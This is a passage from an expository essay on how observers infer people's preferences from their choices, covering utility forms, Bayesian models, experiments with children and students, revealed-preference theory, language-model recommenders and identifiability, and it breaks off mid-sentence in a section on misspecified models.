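Both rules favour (5, 5) for John. He gave up one beach day for two more cruise days, so he presumably prefers the cruise, and (5, 5) has more cruise days than (8, 2). It is also closer to the ratio in his first holiday, which had three beach days for every four cruise days. The utility models also favour (5, 5). With β = 15 and the Beta(2,2) prior, its probability is roughly 68% for substitutes, 93% for Cobb-Douglas and nearly 100% for complements. It is therefore hard to tell from this question alone how people reach their answers.

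The next table compares the rules with the utility model for the intended form, again using averages.

| Stories | Intended utility model | Max Heuristic | Crude Ratio Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Complements | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

A combination of the ratio rule for complements and the Max rule for everything else beats the intended utility model in six of the eleven stories, ties in two and loses in three. This undermines the claim that people calculate utilities. The finding that people treat complements differently still stands, because choosing which rule to apply requires knowing which goods are complements.

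Bergen and colleagues reply that people's judgements were graded. A rule only picks a bundle, whereas participants favoured one bundle more strongly for some quantities than for others, and the utility models captured these differences better. This is reasonable, but a correlation already takes the strength of the judgements into account, and the rules still did about as well as the utility models. Average judgements can also look graded when different people follow different rules.

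A better test would use bundles of very different sizes, as the authors suggest. Given John's first choice, the ratio rule would select three beach days and four cruise days for him over nine and eleven at the same price. The Max rule would select one beach day and six cruise days over ten and five. All three utility functions assign higher utility to the larger holiday in the first case. In the second, the substitutes function does too, unless a cruise day is worth more than nine beach days to John. It would be surprising if many people chose as the rules do.

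### The model already knew the form

The experiment's biggest limitation is that the model's prior nearly fixed the form in each story, which left only the weight to learn. The participants also knew a lot about the form before they saw any choices, because they could read what the goods were. So the study tested whether people learn how much an agent wants of each good once they know how the goods combine, but not whether they can infer from choices how the goods combine.

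Testing that would require unfamiliar goods, such as two chemicals with invented names. Participants could watch someone choose four units of each over ten of one and two of the other, as John did with his holidays. A Bayesian learner would then assign more probability to complements and less to substitutes, and researchers could check whether people's later predictions shifted in the same way.

A smaller weakness is that Bergen and colleagues tuned β and the prior on the weight to these same judgements, which makes the correlations somewhat higher than they would be on new data. This probably doesn't change the comparison between the model and the rules of thumb, because they tuned the rules of thumb too, and two settings can't do much to fit 176 questions.

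Participants said which option John *should* take, so some may have recommended the holiday they would enjoy themselves. The paper doesn't report a group who answered without seeing John's first choice, which would have shown how much of the fit came from participants' own tastes. Similarly, someone who already knows that a bicycle has two wheels can give sensible advice about bicycle parts without learning anything from the agent.

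In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) cite the experiment as evidence that people sometimes do more than add up the values of separate goods, but say that a thorough test is still needed.

### Children judge how strong a preference is

Research on children has tested how observers judge the strength of a preference, which is a different part of the model. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hu and colleagues with 31 preschoolers aged 44 to 63 months. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The children never saw it choose between A and B.

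The puppet had chosen toy B seven times and toy A five times, but 86% of the children said that it preferred A. The researchers also asked whether the puppet would prefer each toy to a new one, D. 82% of the children picked A over D, 57% picked B over D and 36% picked C over D.

The Luce rule explains why consistency should count for more than the number of wins. If the puppet liked A just enough to choose it over C 70% of the time, A would win five times in a row about 17% of the time. If the puppet liked A enough to choose it 95% of the time, A would win five in a row about 77% of the time. Five wins out of five therefore suggest a strong preference, while seven out of ten suggest a weak one. But a child who only compared the percentages, 100% and 70%, would also choose A, so the experiment doesn't show that children use Bayes' rule.

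Children less than half the age of those in the experiment with Squirrel and the red discs also take account of what else was available. Ma and Xu showed 16-month-olds an actor who picked a boring toy six times. Later, 44% of the infants offered her a boring toy if she had passed over more numerous exciting toys, compared with 9% if only boring toys had been available.

Fawcett and Markson gave two-year-olds the harder problem of using an adult's tastes to guess what was in a box. Two actors brought out toys over four rounds, and each liked her own and disliked the other's. The first actor's toys were more fun, so most children shared her taste. Each actor then looked at a hidden toy and said either that it was her favourite or that she disliked it, and the child could choose one of the two.

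A Bayesian solution requires the child to infer which features each actor likes and then which features the hidden toys probably have. Someone who shares the first actor's taste should want the toy she calls her favourite. Lucas and colleagues found that their model predicted the general pattern of choices, but the children's choices were more extreme than its predictions. They suggest that the model should have included a prior assumption that the first actor's toys were popular. They left this out because it would have required another adjustable number.

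They also tried a rival theory of choice, Tversky's *elimination by aspects*. In this theory, a person picks a feature that matters, discards every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. A simple version failed to reproduce many of the basic results. A more flexible version avoided the worst failures but still fitted less well than the Luce rule.

Lucas and colleagues' model adds up values, as the substitutes form does, so its success doesn't show whether children understand that some things are useful only together.

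### Ranking 47 choices

The experiments with children usually collect only one or two answers from each child, which many theories could explain. Jern, Lucas and Kemp wanted a harder test, so they gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made. For 43 of the students, the options were bags of sweets, and the chosen bag always contained a sweet called X. These students ranked the cards from the weakest evidence that the person liked X to the strongest.

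Jern and colleagues had already published this experiment in 2011. The 2017 paper has the same 47 choices and the same numbers of students, and its results closely match the earlier ones, so the two papers appear to report the same data.

The 2017 paper explains the model with a simplified example. Each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, with a 40% probability of being worth 2, and the person chooses by the Luce rule with β = 1. The table shows what the learner should believe about X after each of four choices.

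| Chosen bag | Bags left behind | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 40% |
| A and X | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A, and another with B | 56% |

The learner can infer nothing about X from the first choice because X was in both bags. The second choice is weak evidence, since the person may have wanted A, or just more sweets. In the third, X had to be attractive by itself, and in the fourth it had to be preferred to two alternatives. The students' average rankings put these four cards in the same order.

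The model's ranking of all 47 cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking. This result is much stronger than the correlations in the 2010 study because Jern and colleagues had not adjusted the model to fit the rankings.

They also checked whether students could have reached these rankings with only part of Bayes' rule. One model used only the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite. Its correlation with the students' rankings was −0.51, so it tended to put the cards in the opposite order. It treats a choice from a single bag as strong evidence for X, since a person with only one option is certain to take it. Another model used only how surprising the choice was, and its correlation was 0.74. It fails when there are four bags and all of them contain X, because taking any particular bag is then fairly surprising but gives no evidence about X.

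### Could a list of clues explain the rankings?

People might use a list of clues instead of working backwards from a model of choice. For example, a small chosen bag or a large number of rejected bags suggests that the person wanted what was in the chosen bag. Jern and colleagues wrote down ten such clues and combined them using the weights that best fitted the students' rankings.

When the researchers fitted the weights to some of the cards and tested them on others, the clues had an average correlation of 0.77 with the rankings. The Bayesian model's correlation on the same test cards was 0.98. A more careful fitting method raised the clues' correlation to 0.85. For 13 of the 41 students left after the researchers excluded outliers, all ten clues together could not match the Bayesian model, even when the weights were fitted to that student's own ranking.

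The other 42 students did a version of the task in which the options were sets of electric shocks. They judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person could tolerate shock X. This reverses some of the inferences. Choosing shocks A and X over shock B alone is good evidence that the person can tolerate X, because it means accepting an extra shock.

The model did less well here, with a correlation of 0.90, and the more careful version of the clues was nearly as good at 0.88. A single clue fitted 21 of the 39 remaining students better than the Bayesian model did, though the best clue varied by student. In their 2011 analysis, Jern and colleagues found a group of eight students who seemed to judge how tolerable X was by itself, and a group of twelve who judged whether X was the most tolerable shock. Lists of clues fitted nine others better, and ten fitted no group. An average over students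 like these can follow Bayes' rule more closely than many of the individual students do.

In one later experiment, two clues about who likes X more conflict. Lee takes a bag containing X and A and leaves two bags, each with two other sweets. Rachel takes a bag with only X and leaves two bags, each with one other sweet. Rachel's smaller bag suggests that she likes X more, but Lee turned down more sweets, which suggests that he does. The psychologist Newtson had found in 1974 that people think Rachel likes X more in a case like this, but his theory couldn't explain why.

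The Bayesian model can distinguish between Rachel and Lee, but only slightly. With the values from the simplified example, the probability that X is worth 2 rises from 40% to 55.6% for Rachel and 54.5% for Lee. The twenty people who judged this pair in the replication by Jern and colleagues also thought, on average, that Rachel liked X more. The experiment was too small to show whether the strength of people's judgements matches such a slight difference.

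The journal later published a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to “People learn other people’s preferences through inverse decision-making”* (2018), which is worth checking if you need the exact figures.

### People expect some mistakes

Seeing an agent make the same choice again is useful evidence about her preferences if she sometimes makes mistakes, but it adds nothing if she always takes the best option. Jern and colleagues used this difference to find out what people assume about the agents they watch.

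Thirty people compared eight pairs of observations. In one kind of pair, one person had made the same choice more often than the other. A learner who expected perfect choices would have rated the two sides of each pair as equally good evidence, but in all eight pairs the participants on average thought the side that the Luce rule favours gave better evidence.

This supports a finite β, but not the Luce rule in particular. When Jern and colleagues replaced the Luce rule with two other rules for noisy choice, the correlations for the sweets were still 0.97 and 0.96. For the shocks, one alternative did as well as the Luce rule and the other did clearly worse, with a correlation of 0.71.

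They also point out that nobody would expect a person to hesitate between $10 and $20. Using a single β for John's holidays led to the same problem. People may also allow for systematic mistakes, such as those caused by false beliefs, which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied in a separate paper.

Like the research on children, the experiments with sweets assume that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Jern and colleagues describe what would change without this assumption. Suppose somebody takes a box containing X, a Blu-ray disc and a Blu-ray player. The disc and the player are much more valuable together, so the person could easily have chosen the box for them, and the choice should be weaker evidence that the person likes X. Jern and colleagues did not test this prediction.

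### Predicting how others share money

Stanley and colleagues tested whether people update over a longer series of choices. They had 83 students watch four computer characters choose between two ways of splitting points with another player. After watching a choice, the student predicted what the same character would do next. Each student made 160 predictions and never found out whether they were right.

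The characters differed in how much they valued their own points and the other player's. The utilitarian character valued both equally, the selfish one valued only its own, and the competitive one wanted the other player to have less. The fourth, a masochist, wanted fewer points for itself. A single choice rarely identified the character. For example, a character that chose an option with four more points for itself and two more for the other player could have been any of the first three.

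The researchers' *Utility Bayesian Model* assigns probabilities to a fine grid of possible weights on the two players' points and updates them after each choice. They compared it with models that don't learn, models that use only the last choice, and models that sort people into a few types. The table gives each model's total loss, where lower is better. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the students' predictions, assuming all 83 students answered every question.

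| Model | Loss | Typical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 | 65% |
| Best model with a few types | about 8,470 | 53% |
| Starting beliefs, no learning | 10,684 | 45% |
| Last choice only | 12,058 | 40% |
| Good and evil types | 14,640 | 33% |
| Altruistic, selfish and competitive types | 16,905 | 28% |
| The four true types in their true proportions | 17,381 | 27% |

These results suggest that people combine their prior beliefs with what they observe, and that they think of others as more or less generous rather than sorting them into types. Stanley and colleagues found the best model with types by searching through more than 15,000, so they did not just compare their own model with a few weak ones.

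Still, most of the other models in the table are very weak. A model that gave every prediction a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 9,200, which is lower than the loss of every model in the last five rows. The paper's baseline for chance is 13,272, roughly the loss of a model that picks its probabilities at random. The Bayesian model also beats the 50% model, but by less than it beats this baseline.

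The researchers also fitted the Bayesian model's starting beliefs to each student, while the last three models in the table had fixed beliefs. They did the same for the best model of types, so that comparison is fairer. The Bayesian model still did clearly better, though on the predictions used for fitting rather than on new ones.

As before, the model had to learn only weights. It takes a weighted sum of the two players' points, as the substitutes form does, except that a weight can be negative.

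A second experiment provides more evidence about which forms of utility function fit people's choices. Stanley and colleagues had 73 students play repeatedly with one another, sometimes choosing a split and sometimes predicting the other person's choice. They fitted 526 utility functions to these choices and predictions. Functions that use the smaller of two payoffs, as the complements form does, or the larger generally fitted worse than similar functions that use neither. The best-fitting function added up both players' gains and subtracted separate penalties for being behind and for being ahead.

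But when the researchers allowed a second function, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the first. A learner predicting these students would therefore need to be uncertain about the function's form as well as its weights. The fits treated each student's beliefs as fixed during the game, so they don't show whether students learned the forms of one another's functions.

At the start, the students correctly expected others to care mostly about their own points. They also expected people to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but the choices showed the opposite.

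### Language models

A language model faces the same problem when it recommends something to a user whose earlier choices it has seen. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with a program that does the Bayesian calculation exactly. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and was then told which one the user wanted. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

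The Bayesian program improved as it processed more choices. The language models, which included Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, improved little after the first round. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models available in late 2026.

The researchers then trained some of the models to imitate the Bayesian program. This worked better than training them on the correct answers, even though the program often guessed wrongly in the early rounds, because its guesses showed what it was reasonable to conclude from the evidence so far, while the correct answers showed only what the user wanted. The trained models also did better on tasks they had not practised, such as recommending hotels. The simulated users valued each flight by adding up the values of its features, so this experiment didn't test different forms either.

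*Learning to be Homo Economicus* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem that comes closer to doing so. An investor divides a budget between two assets, and only one of them, chosen at random, will pay out. Her portfolio is a bundle (A, B). If she cares only about the average payout, the two assets are substitutes, and she buys whichever is cheaper. If she cares only about the worst case, they are complements, and she buys equal amounts. Most investors fall somewhere in between.

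The researchers showed a version of OpenAI's GPT, from January 2024 or earlier, a sample of a person's choices and asked it to recommend portfolios. It recommended safer portfolios to people who had avoided risk. It did less well with *disappointment aversion*, giving extra weight to the worse of the two outcomes. Disappointment aversion puts a kink in the indifference curves where the two amounts are equal, similar to the corner in the curves for complements but less sharp.

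## Which choices can tell the forms apart, and which cannot?

John's two choices left complements only slightly ahead of Cobb-Douglas. More choices would usually help, but some kinds of choice would not, however many we observed. In statistics, a kind of data *identifies* a hypothesis if an unlimited amount of it would single that hypothesis out. Purchases on a budget show most clearly what determines whether choices can do this.

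### Two shopping trips

Suppose beach days (A) and cruise days (B) cost £100 each, and John spends £800 on four of each. If α is 0.5, this purchase fits all three forms. Under Cobb-Douglas he splits his money evenly, and under complements he wants equal numbers. Under substitutes he likes every split of the eight days equally, including four of each.

The next year a cruise day costs £300 and he has £1,200, and each of the three forms now predicts a different choice. With Cobb-Douglas preferences he again splits his money evenly and buys (6, 2). With complements he buys (3, 3), since one day of each costs £400. With substitutes he spends everything on the cheaper good and buys (12, 0).

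The first trip provides some evidence about the form if John makes mistakes. Suppose he can book only whole days, so that £800 buys nine different packages, and he follows the Luce rule with β = 2. He picks (4, 4) with a probability of 47% under complements, 30% under Cobb-Douglas and 11% under substitutes, where all nine packages tie. His choice therefore favours complements and Cobb-Douglas, which predict (4, 4), over substitutes, which only permits it.

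Giving John more money at the old prices would not help tell the forms apart. In all three formulas, doubling both amounts doubles the utility, so the proportions he wants don't depend on his budget. With £1,600 he could buy (8, 8) under any of the forms. If he never made mistakes, a thousand trips at equal prices could not separate complements from Cobb-Douglas. This is true even when he buys unequal amounts. Six beach days and three cruise days for £900 fit either form, though each form needs a different weight.

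### What a price change reveals

The CES formula, which covers the three forms and everything between them, shows why prices have to change. When John has spent his budget as well as he can, the last pound spent on each good adds the same utility. Otherwise he could gain by moving a pound from one good to the other. One more unit of A adds utility in proportion to αA^(ρ−1), and one more unit of B in proportion to (1−α)B^(ρ−1). Dividing each by its price gives

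αA^(ρ−1) / pA = (1−α)B^(ρ−1) / pB

and rearranging gives

(A/B)^(1−ρ) = (α/(1−α)) · (pB/pA)

Taking logarithms and dividing by 1−ρ, with σ = 1/(1−ρ) for the elasticity of substitution, we get

ln(A/B) = σ·ln(α/(1−α)) + σ·ln(pB/pA)

This equation gives a straight line when we plot the log of the ratio John buys against the log of the price ratio. The slope is σ, and the height at equal prices is σ·ln(α/(1−α)). One price ratio gives only one point, and many lines pass through it, so we need a second price ratio to determine σ and α. For example, the purchase of (6, 3) at equal prices fits σ = 1 with α = 0.67, but also σ = 0.5 with α = 0.8 and σ = 2 with α = 0.59.

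The table shows what John would buy on the second trip at several elasticities, with α at 0.5.

| σ | Form | Purchase at £100 and £300 | Spent on beach | Spent on cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complements | (3, 3) | £300 | £900 |
| 0.5 | in between | (4.4, 2.5) | £440 | £760 |
| 1 | Cobb-Douglas | (6, 2) | £600 | £600 |
| 2 | in between | (9, 1) | £900 | £300 |
| infinite | Substitutes | (12, 0) | £1,200 | £0 |

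The spending columns offer a quick test. When cruise days become more expensive, John spends a larger share of his money on them if σ is below 1 and a smaller share if σ is above 1.

Balcan and colleagues prove that two purchases are enough to learn CES preferences over any number of goods, provided σ is finite and the learner can set the prices. The learner first sets all prices equal, then sets them to 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each extra good adds one unknown weight, but it also adds one more ratio that can be read from each purchase.

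The proof assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that the learner sees exact amounts. In practice the two price ratios should be far apart. If cruise days had risen only to £110, John would have bought (6, 5.5) under Cobb-Douglas and (5.7, 5.7) under complements, and rounding to whole days would have hidden the difference.

A bicycle buyer who takes two wheels per frame at any prices has a slope of 0, which correctly indicates complements. But the weights drop out of the standard CES formula in that limit, so the learner should trust the elasticity and ignore the weight.

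Economists have also asked what a learner could conclude from price changes without assuming CES or any other formula. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *On behavioral complementarity and its implications*, start from the market sense of the word, in which demand for one good falls when the other's price rises. If the agent has a fixed sum of money to spend, the preferences that produce this pattern range from perfect complements to Cobb-Douglas. So a shop that sells fewer wheels after raising the price of frames cannot conclude that its customers find wheels useless without frames. If the agent's income comes from selling goods she already owns, the same pattern essentially implies perfect complements. *Testable Implications of Gross Substitutes in Demand*, by the same three economists, gives a similar formula-free test for the opposite pattern, in which demand for one good rises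 when the other's price rises.

### Some utility function always fits

So far we have assumed that John's preferences belong to one of the forms or to the CES family. Without that assumption, we could predict much less from his purchases about what he will do next.

Some sets of purchases fit no utility function. Suppose John buys (2, 4) when beach days cost £100 and cruise days £200, and (4, 2) when the prices are swapped. Each time he spends £1,000 when the other bundle would have cost £800, so his choices imply that he prefers each bundle to the other. Economists call purchases *consistent* if they contain no contradictions of this kind, including those that involve a longer chain of bundles.

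In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite set of consistent purchases fits some utility function that increases with each good and is concave, which means roughly that mixtures are at least as good as extremes. His proof shows how to build such a function from flat pieces.

For the Cobb-Douglas buyer who took (4, 4) and then (6, 2), one such function is

u(A, B) = min(A + B, A + 3B − 4)

Each trip contributes one piece, with that trip's prices as the coefficients. Both of John's purchases have a utility of 8. No other bundle he could have afforded on either trip has a higher utility, though some tie. The function therefore explains his choices as well as Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5 does.

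Now suppose beach days cost £300, cruise days cost £100, and he has £1,200 again. Cobb-Douglas predicts (2, 6), while the other function predicts (0, 12), all of them cruise days. The two trips favour neither prediction, so a learner who predicts (2, 6) is relying partly on the data and partly on an earlier decision about which formulas to consider.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, use Afriat's theorem to explain why rationalising past purchases is easier than predicting new ones. Utility functions built by Afriat's method take about as much information to describe as the purchases they explain, so they tend to overfit the sample. Zadimoghaddam and Roth also cite a stronger result by Beigman and Vohra. If the learner assumes only that utility increases with each good, no finite number of purchases can guarantee useful predictions for every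 possible pattern of prices and budgets, however much computing power the learner has.

This seems to me the best defence of starting from three simple forms. They are surely false in detail, but a learner who makes no assumptions of this kind can't predict anything.

### How many purchases a restricted learner needs

Guarantees become possible once the learner restricts the candidate utility functions. Zadimoghaddam and Roth suppose that each day's prices and budget come at random from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know. The learner sees some purchases and succeeds if it can then predict almost all future ones.

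For substitutes, their method keeps an upper and a lower bound on the relative value of every pair of goods. If John buys only beach days when they cost £100 and cruise days cost £200, a beach day must be worth at least half a cruise day to him. Later purchases tighten the bounds until they predict nearly every choice he is likely to face. With d goods and an error rate of ε, the method needs roughly d²/ε purchases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Balcan and colleagues reduced this to roughly d/ε and showed that no method can do much better. For ten goods and a 5% error rate, these formulas give 2,000 and 200.

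They also compared this with a learner who can choose the prices.

| Preferences | Purchases needed if the learner sets prices | Purchases needed if prices are random |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | grows with the number of goods and the precision of the weights | about d/ε |
| Complements | 1 | a fixed number |
| CES | 2 | about d/ε, if the learner knows ρ |

Substitutes have the simplest formula but take the most purchases to learn. A buyer of substitutes spends all her money on one good until the price ratio crosses a threshold, so each purchase shows only which side of the threshold she is on. If John buys only beach days at equal prices, α is above 0.5. The learner can then raise the price of beach days until he switches, halving the range of possible weights each time. Ten purchases narrow α to a range about 0.001 wide, whereas a buyer of complements reveals her ideal ratio in her first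 purchase.

Two entries in the table apply only if the learner already knows the form. One purchase is enough for complements only if the learner knows that the goods are complements. The result for CES at random prices holds only if the learner knows ρ, which determines the form.

The guarantees for random prices also apply only to future purchases drawn from the same distribution. If all John's trips have equal prices, the learner can predict his next trip at equal prices perfectly without determining whether he has complements or Cobb-Douglas preferences. Its predictions may then be wrong if the price of cruises triples.

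In the second class that Zadimoghaddam and Roth study, utility is a sum of concave functions, one for each good. Cobb-Douglas preferences can be written this way, because the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas formula is such a sum and leads to exactly the same purchases. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply, though, because it requires functions that don't bend too sharply, and the logarithm does near zero. Complements can't be rewritten as a sum, because a third bicycle wheel is useless with one frame but not with two.

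### The problem of units

Replacing a formula by its logarithm makes no difference as long as John makes no mistakes, but under the Luce rule it does.

The Cobb-Douglas formula at α = 0.5, which is the square root of A × B, ranks all bundles in the same order as A × B itself. If John picks (3, 4) over (4, 2) 78% of the time, the square root fits his choices with β = 2, and the product fits them with β at about 0.32. The learner can tell the two formulas apart by asking John to choose between (4, 4) and (10, 2) enough times. With those values of β, the square root predicts that he will take (4, 4) 28% of the time, and the product predicts 22%.

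But no number of repetitions would reveal the scale of the utilities. As Helzner (2026) explains in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, doubling every utility and halving β leaves the odds between any two options unchanged, so choices reveal only the product of β and the utilities.

This matters only when the learner compares forms, because it has assumed the same β for all of them. Within a single form, it can fix the scale by convention. Doubling the complements formula to 2·min(αA, (1−α)B) doesn't change which bundles the agent prefers, but with β still at 2, it raises the posterior for complements after John's two choices from 48% to 55%. Under the doubled formula, an agent with complements preferences picks its preferred bundle more reliably, and John mostly picked the bundles such an agent would prefer.

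A sensible learner would therefore choose the scale deliberately. Helzner gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, but he warns that this makes results comparable only when the set of outcomes stays the same. Holidays have no best outcome because they could always be longer, so we could instead give a bundle with one day of each good a utility of 1 under every hypothesis. Substitutes and Cobb-Douglas already satisfy this, and complements do if we divide the formula by the smaller of α and 1−α. The posterior for complements is then 57%.

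Complements come out ahead on every scale, so that part of the conclusion is fairly safe. But none of these three figures is the correct one, and a learner who reported "48%" without mentioning the scale would overstate its precision. The learner could instead infer a separate β for each form, which removes the fixed scale, but the probabilities would then depend on its prior for each β.

### Which question to ask next

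A learner who can choose what to offer John should prefer questions whose answers it expects to learn from. Barlas and Salako use the standard measure of this, the *expected information gain*, which is the average amount by which the answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy. For an answer with two possibilities, one of which has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

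The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer the learner is sure of has an entropy of 0. The information that a question carries about the form is then

information = H(averaged prediction) − average of H(each form's prediction)

The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the form were known. A question is therefore useful only if the forms predict different answers and each gives its predicted answer a fairly high probability. Asking John to toss a coin would maximise the first term, but the second would be just as large.

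With the nine hypotheses at their starting prior and β = 2, the three forms predict that (3, 4) will be chosen over (4, 2) with probabilities of 68%, 63% and 72%. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.908 bits, and the three separate entropies average 0.903 bits, so the choice is expected to give 0.005 bits of information about the form. For (4, 4) against (10, 2), the predictions are 16%, 65% and 38%, and the same calculation gives 0.969 − 0.839 = 0.13 bits, about 25 times as much.

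The first question is still useful for learning the weight, which was all Bergen and colleagues needed to learn. It provides 0.14 bits of information about the form and the weight together, nearly all of it about the weight.

The next table adds other questions. The last column uses the scale on which one day of each good has a utility of 1.

| Question | Bits about the form | Bits on the common scale |
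|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) or (4, 2) | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| (5, 5) or (8, 2) | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| (2, 2) or (1, 1) | 0.045 | 0 |
| (4, 4) or (10, 2) | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| (4, 4) or (1, 12) | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Everyone prefers two days of each to one day of each, so the question in the third row should reveal nothing about the form. On the original scale it appears to give nine times as much information as the first row, but only because the complements formula produces smaller numbers and so predicts more mistakes. A program that chose questions using the original scale might select uninformative ones like this. The best two questions are the same on both scales, and both compare a balanced package with a lopsided one.

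The amount of information a question provides also changes as the learner observes more choices. After John's two choices, asking him to choose between (4, 4) and (1, 12) provides 0.41 bits about the form, twice as much as at the start. His choices suggest that he likes cruises, which makes a package full of cruise days a more informative test. The question about (5, 5) and (8, 2) has dropped to 0.02 bits, because nearly every hypothesis that is still plausible predicts the same choice.

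Finding the best question at each step takes a lot of computation, and the best single question may not belong to the best series. Barlas and Salako used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to train programs to plan ten questions in a row for simulated people with CES preferences. Each question involved two baskets of three goods, so the programs had to choose six amounts, each up to 100 units. An answer on a sliding scale can carry more than one bit of information, so ten answers can carry far more than ten bits.

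Computing the exact information gain takes too much computation here, so the researchers estimated a lower and an upper bound. Converted to bits, the information gain averaged at least 20.3 for the best program's questions and at most 17.4 for questions chosen at random. Planning the questions therefore gained about three bits or more, equivalent to cutting the remaining possibilities to an eighth. The best program still did better when the researchers changed a setting of the simulated people after training, with at least 18.3 bits against at most 14.1.

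Random questions did quite well, so a learner who can ask thirty of them may not need thirteen hours of training to plan ten questions. The experiment also left out complements, where a well-chosen question should help most.

### Goods that never appear apart, or never together

The learner cannot tell all the forms apart if no option combines the two goods. Suppose the travel agent sells only pure beach holidays and pure cruises. Under complements and Cobb-Douglas, every holiday has a utility of zero, so John should choose at random. If he does, the learner can rule out most versions of substitutes, but it cannot learn from these choices which of the other two forms is true or how he weighs the goods.

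Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) prove a similar result in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* for consumers who are discovering their own tastes. A consumer tries bundles and notices how much she enjoys each one, with some random variation. In the basic model, a bundle's value is the sum of its goods' values, and the quickest way to learn is to try the goods one at a time. An appendix adds an *interaction* for each pair of goods, positive if they are better together and negative if they are worse. Trying goods one at a time then fails, because an interaction only shows up when both goods are present.

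Suppose she gets 3 units of enjoyment from coffee, 1 from milk and 6 from coffee with milk. However many times she drinks them separately, she will learn only the 3 and the 1, and adding those would lead her to expect 4 from the combination. She has to try them together to discover the other 2. Wheels and frames are the extreme case, in which each is worth nothing alone and all the value comes from combining them.

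She therefore needs to try single goods and pairs. For ten goods, she must estimate 10 values and 45 interactions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of goods. If she tries only singles and pairs, her estimate of how coffee goes with milk does not depend directly on her estimate for a good outside the pair, such as jam. The model includes only interactions between two goods, so it would miss a recipe that needs three ingredients.

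Goods that always come in the same proportions also act as a single good, and no amount of experience can show how much each contributes. Della Lena and colleagues had this problem when they applied their model to films, treating each film as a bundle of actors and its box-office earnings as the audience's enjoyment. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appeared in exactly the same films in their data, so the method could not estimate either actor's contribution. One film with only one of them in it would have been enough to start separating the two.

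The same holds for John. If every package on offer has two beach days per cruise day, longer packages are better under each form. The learner therefore finds out nothing about the form or the weight, however many times it sees him choose.

In both cases, someone other than the learner chooses which bundles are on offer. Della Lena and colleagues point out that a seller can use this power to slow learning by repeating already popular combinations, or to speed it up by offering unusual ones. A learner who studies purchases from a shop should therefore ask how the shop chose what to sell.

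### When the agent is unsure of the outcome

John knew what each package contained. People often choose without knowing what they will get, which can make their preferences easier or harder to learn.

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show how uncertainty can help reveal a decision-maker's preferences. Their example is an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers during an outbreak. If a perfectly accurate test has come back negative, every official lets the traveller go, and the decision reveals nothing about the official's values. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials who care more about public health and officials who care more about freedom of movement will decide differently.

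Let c be the loss from quarantining a healthy traveller and 1−c the loss from releasing an infected one. If the probability of infection is q, the expected loss is (1−q)·c from quarantine and q·(1−c) from release, so quarantine is better when q is greater than c. An official who releases everyone below 20% and quarantines everyone above 30% must therefore have a c between 0.2 and 0.3, which makes a needless quarantine 0.25 to 0.43 times as bad as a missed infection.

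As with the buyer of substitutes, the learner is looking for a threshold, c, and only cases near c narrow it down. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find c to within ε is proportional to 1/ε and inversely proportional to how densely the cases cluster around c. If every case is clear-cut, none is near c, so the learner can never find it.

The proof assumes that the learner, like the official, knows q for each traveller. A learner who doesn't know q can explain the same decision in many ways. An official who quarantines a man with a cough may put the man's chance of infection at 40% and have a threshold of 35%, or put it at 10% and have a threshold of 5%.

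Choices over bundles can also reflect both what an agent wants and what she believes. An agent who owns a frame and leaves a pair of wheels on the shelf may not want a bicycle, or she may doubt that the wheels fit. Her expected gain from the wheels is the probability she assigns to a fit times the value she places on a bicycle, and one choice can't separate the two. If the shop guaranteed the fit, doubt would no longer affect her choice, and the choice would be evidence about what she wants.

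Helzner tested how much this kind of remedy helps. He simulated agents whose beliefs and utilities were both unknown to the learner. From their choices the learner could recover β well, but it could hardly tell beliefs from utilities, because a change in one could almost offset a change in the other. He then added gambles with stated probabilities, which in principle identify the utilities because the learner no longer has to guess what the agent believes. But with the same total number of choices, including these gambles narrowed the learner's range of uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%.

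The two papers don't contradict each other, since one takes the agent's beliefs as known and the other has to infer them. But Helzner's result is a warning that identifiability, which concerns unlimited data, may mean little for a learner with a few hundred choices. He did not pick his gambles for how much they would reveal about the utilities, and he leaves to future work the question of how far the gap would narrow with more informative ones.

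## What goes wrong when the agent fits none of the forms or makes systematic mistakes?

So far, the learner's list has always included John's true utility function, and he has chosen by the Luce rule. But the list may leave out his utility function, or his choices may depart from his utility in ways the rule doesn't allow for. Both are cases of *misspecification*, and the learner still ends up with a posterior, often a very confident one.

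### A fridge with room for three litres

Rosa buys milk and orange juice. She values a litre of each equally, but she can't finish more than three litres of milk before it goes off. Her utility for A litres of milk and B litres of juice is

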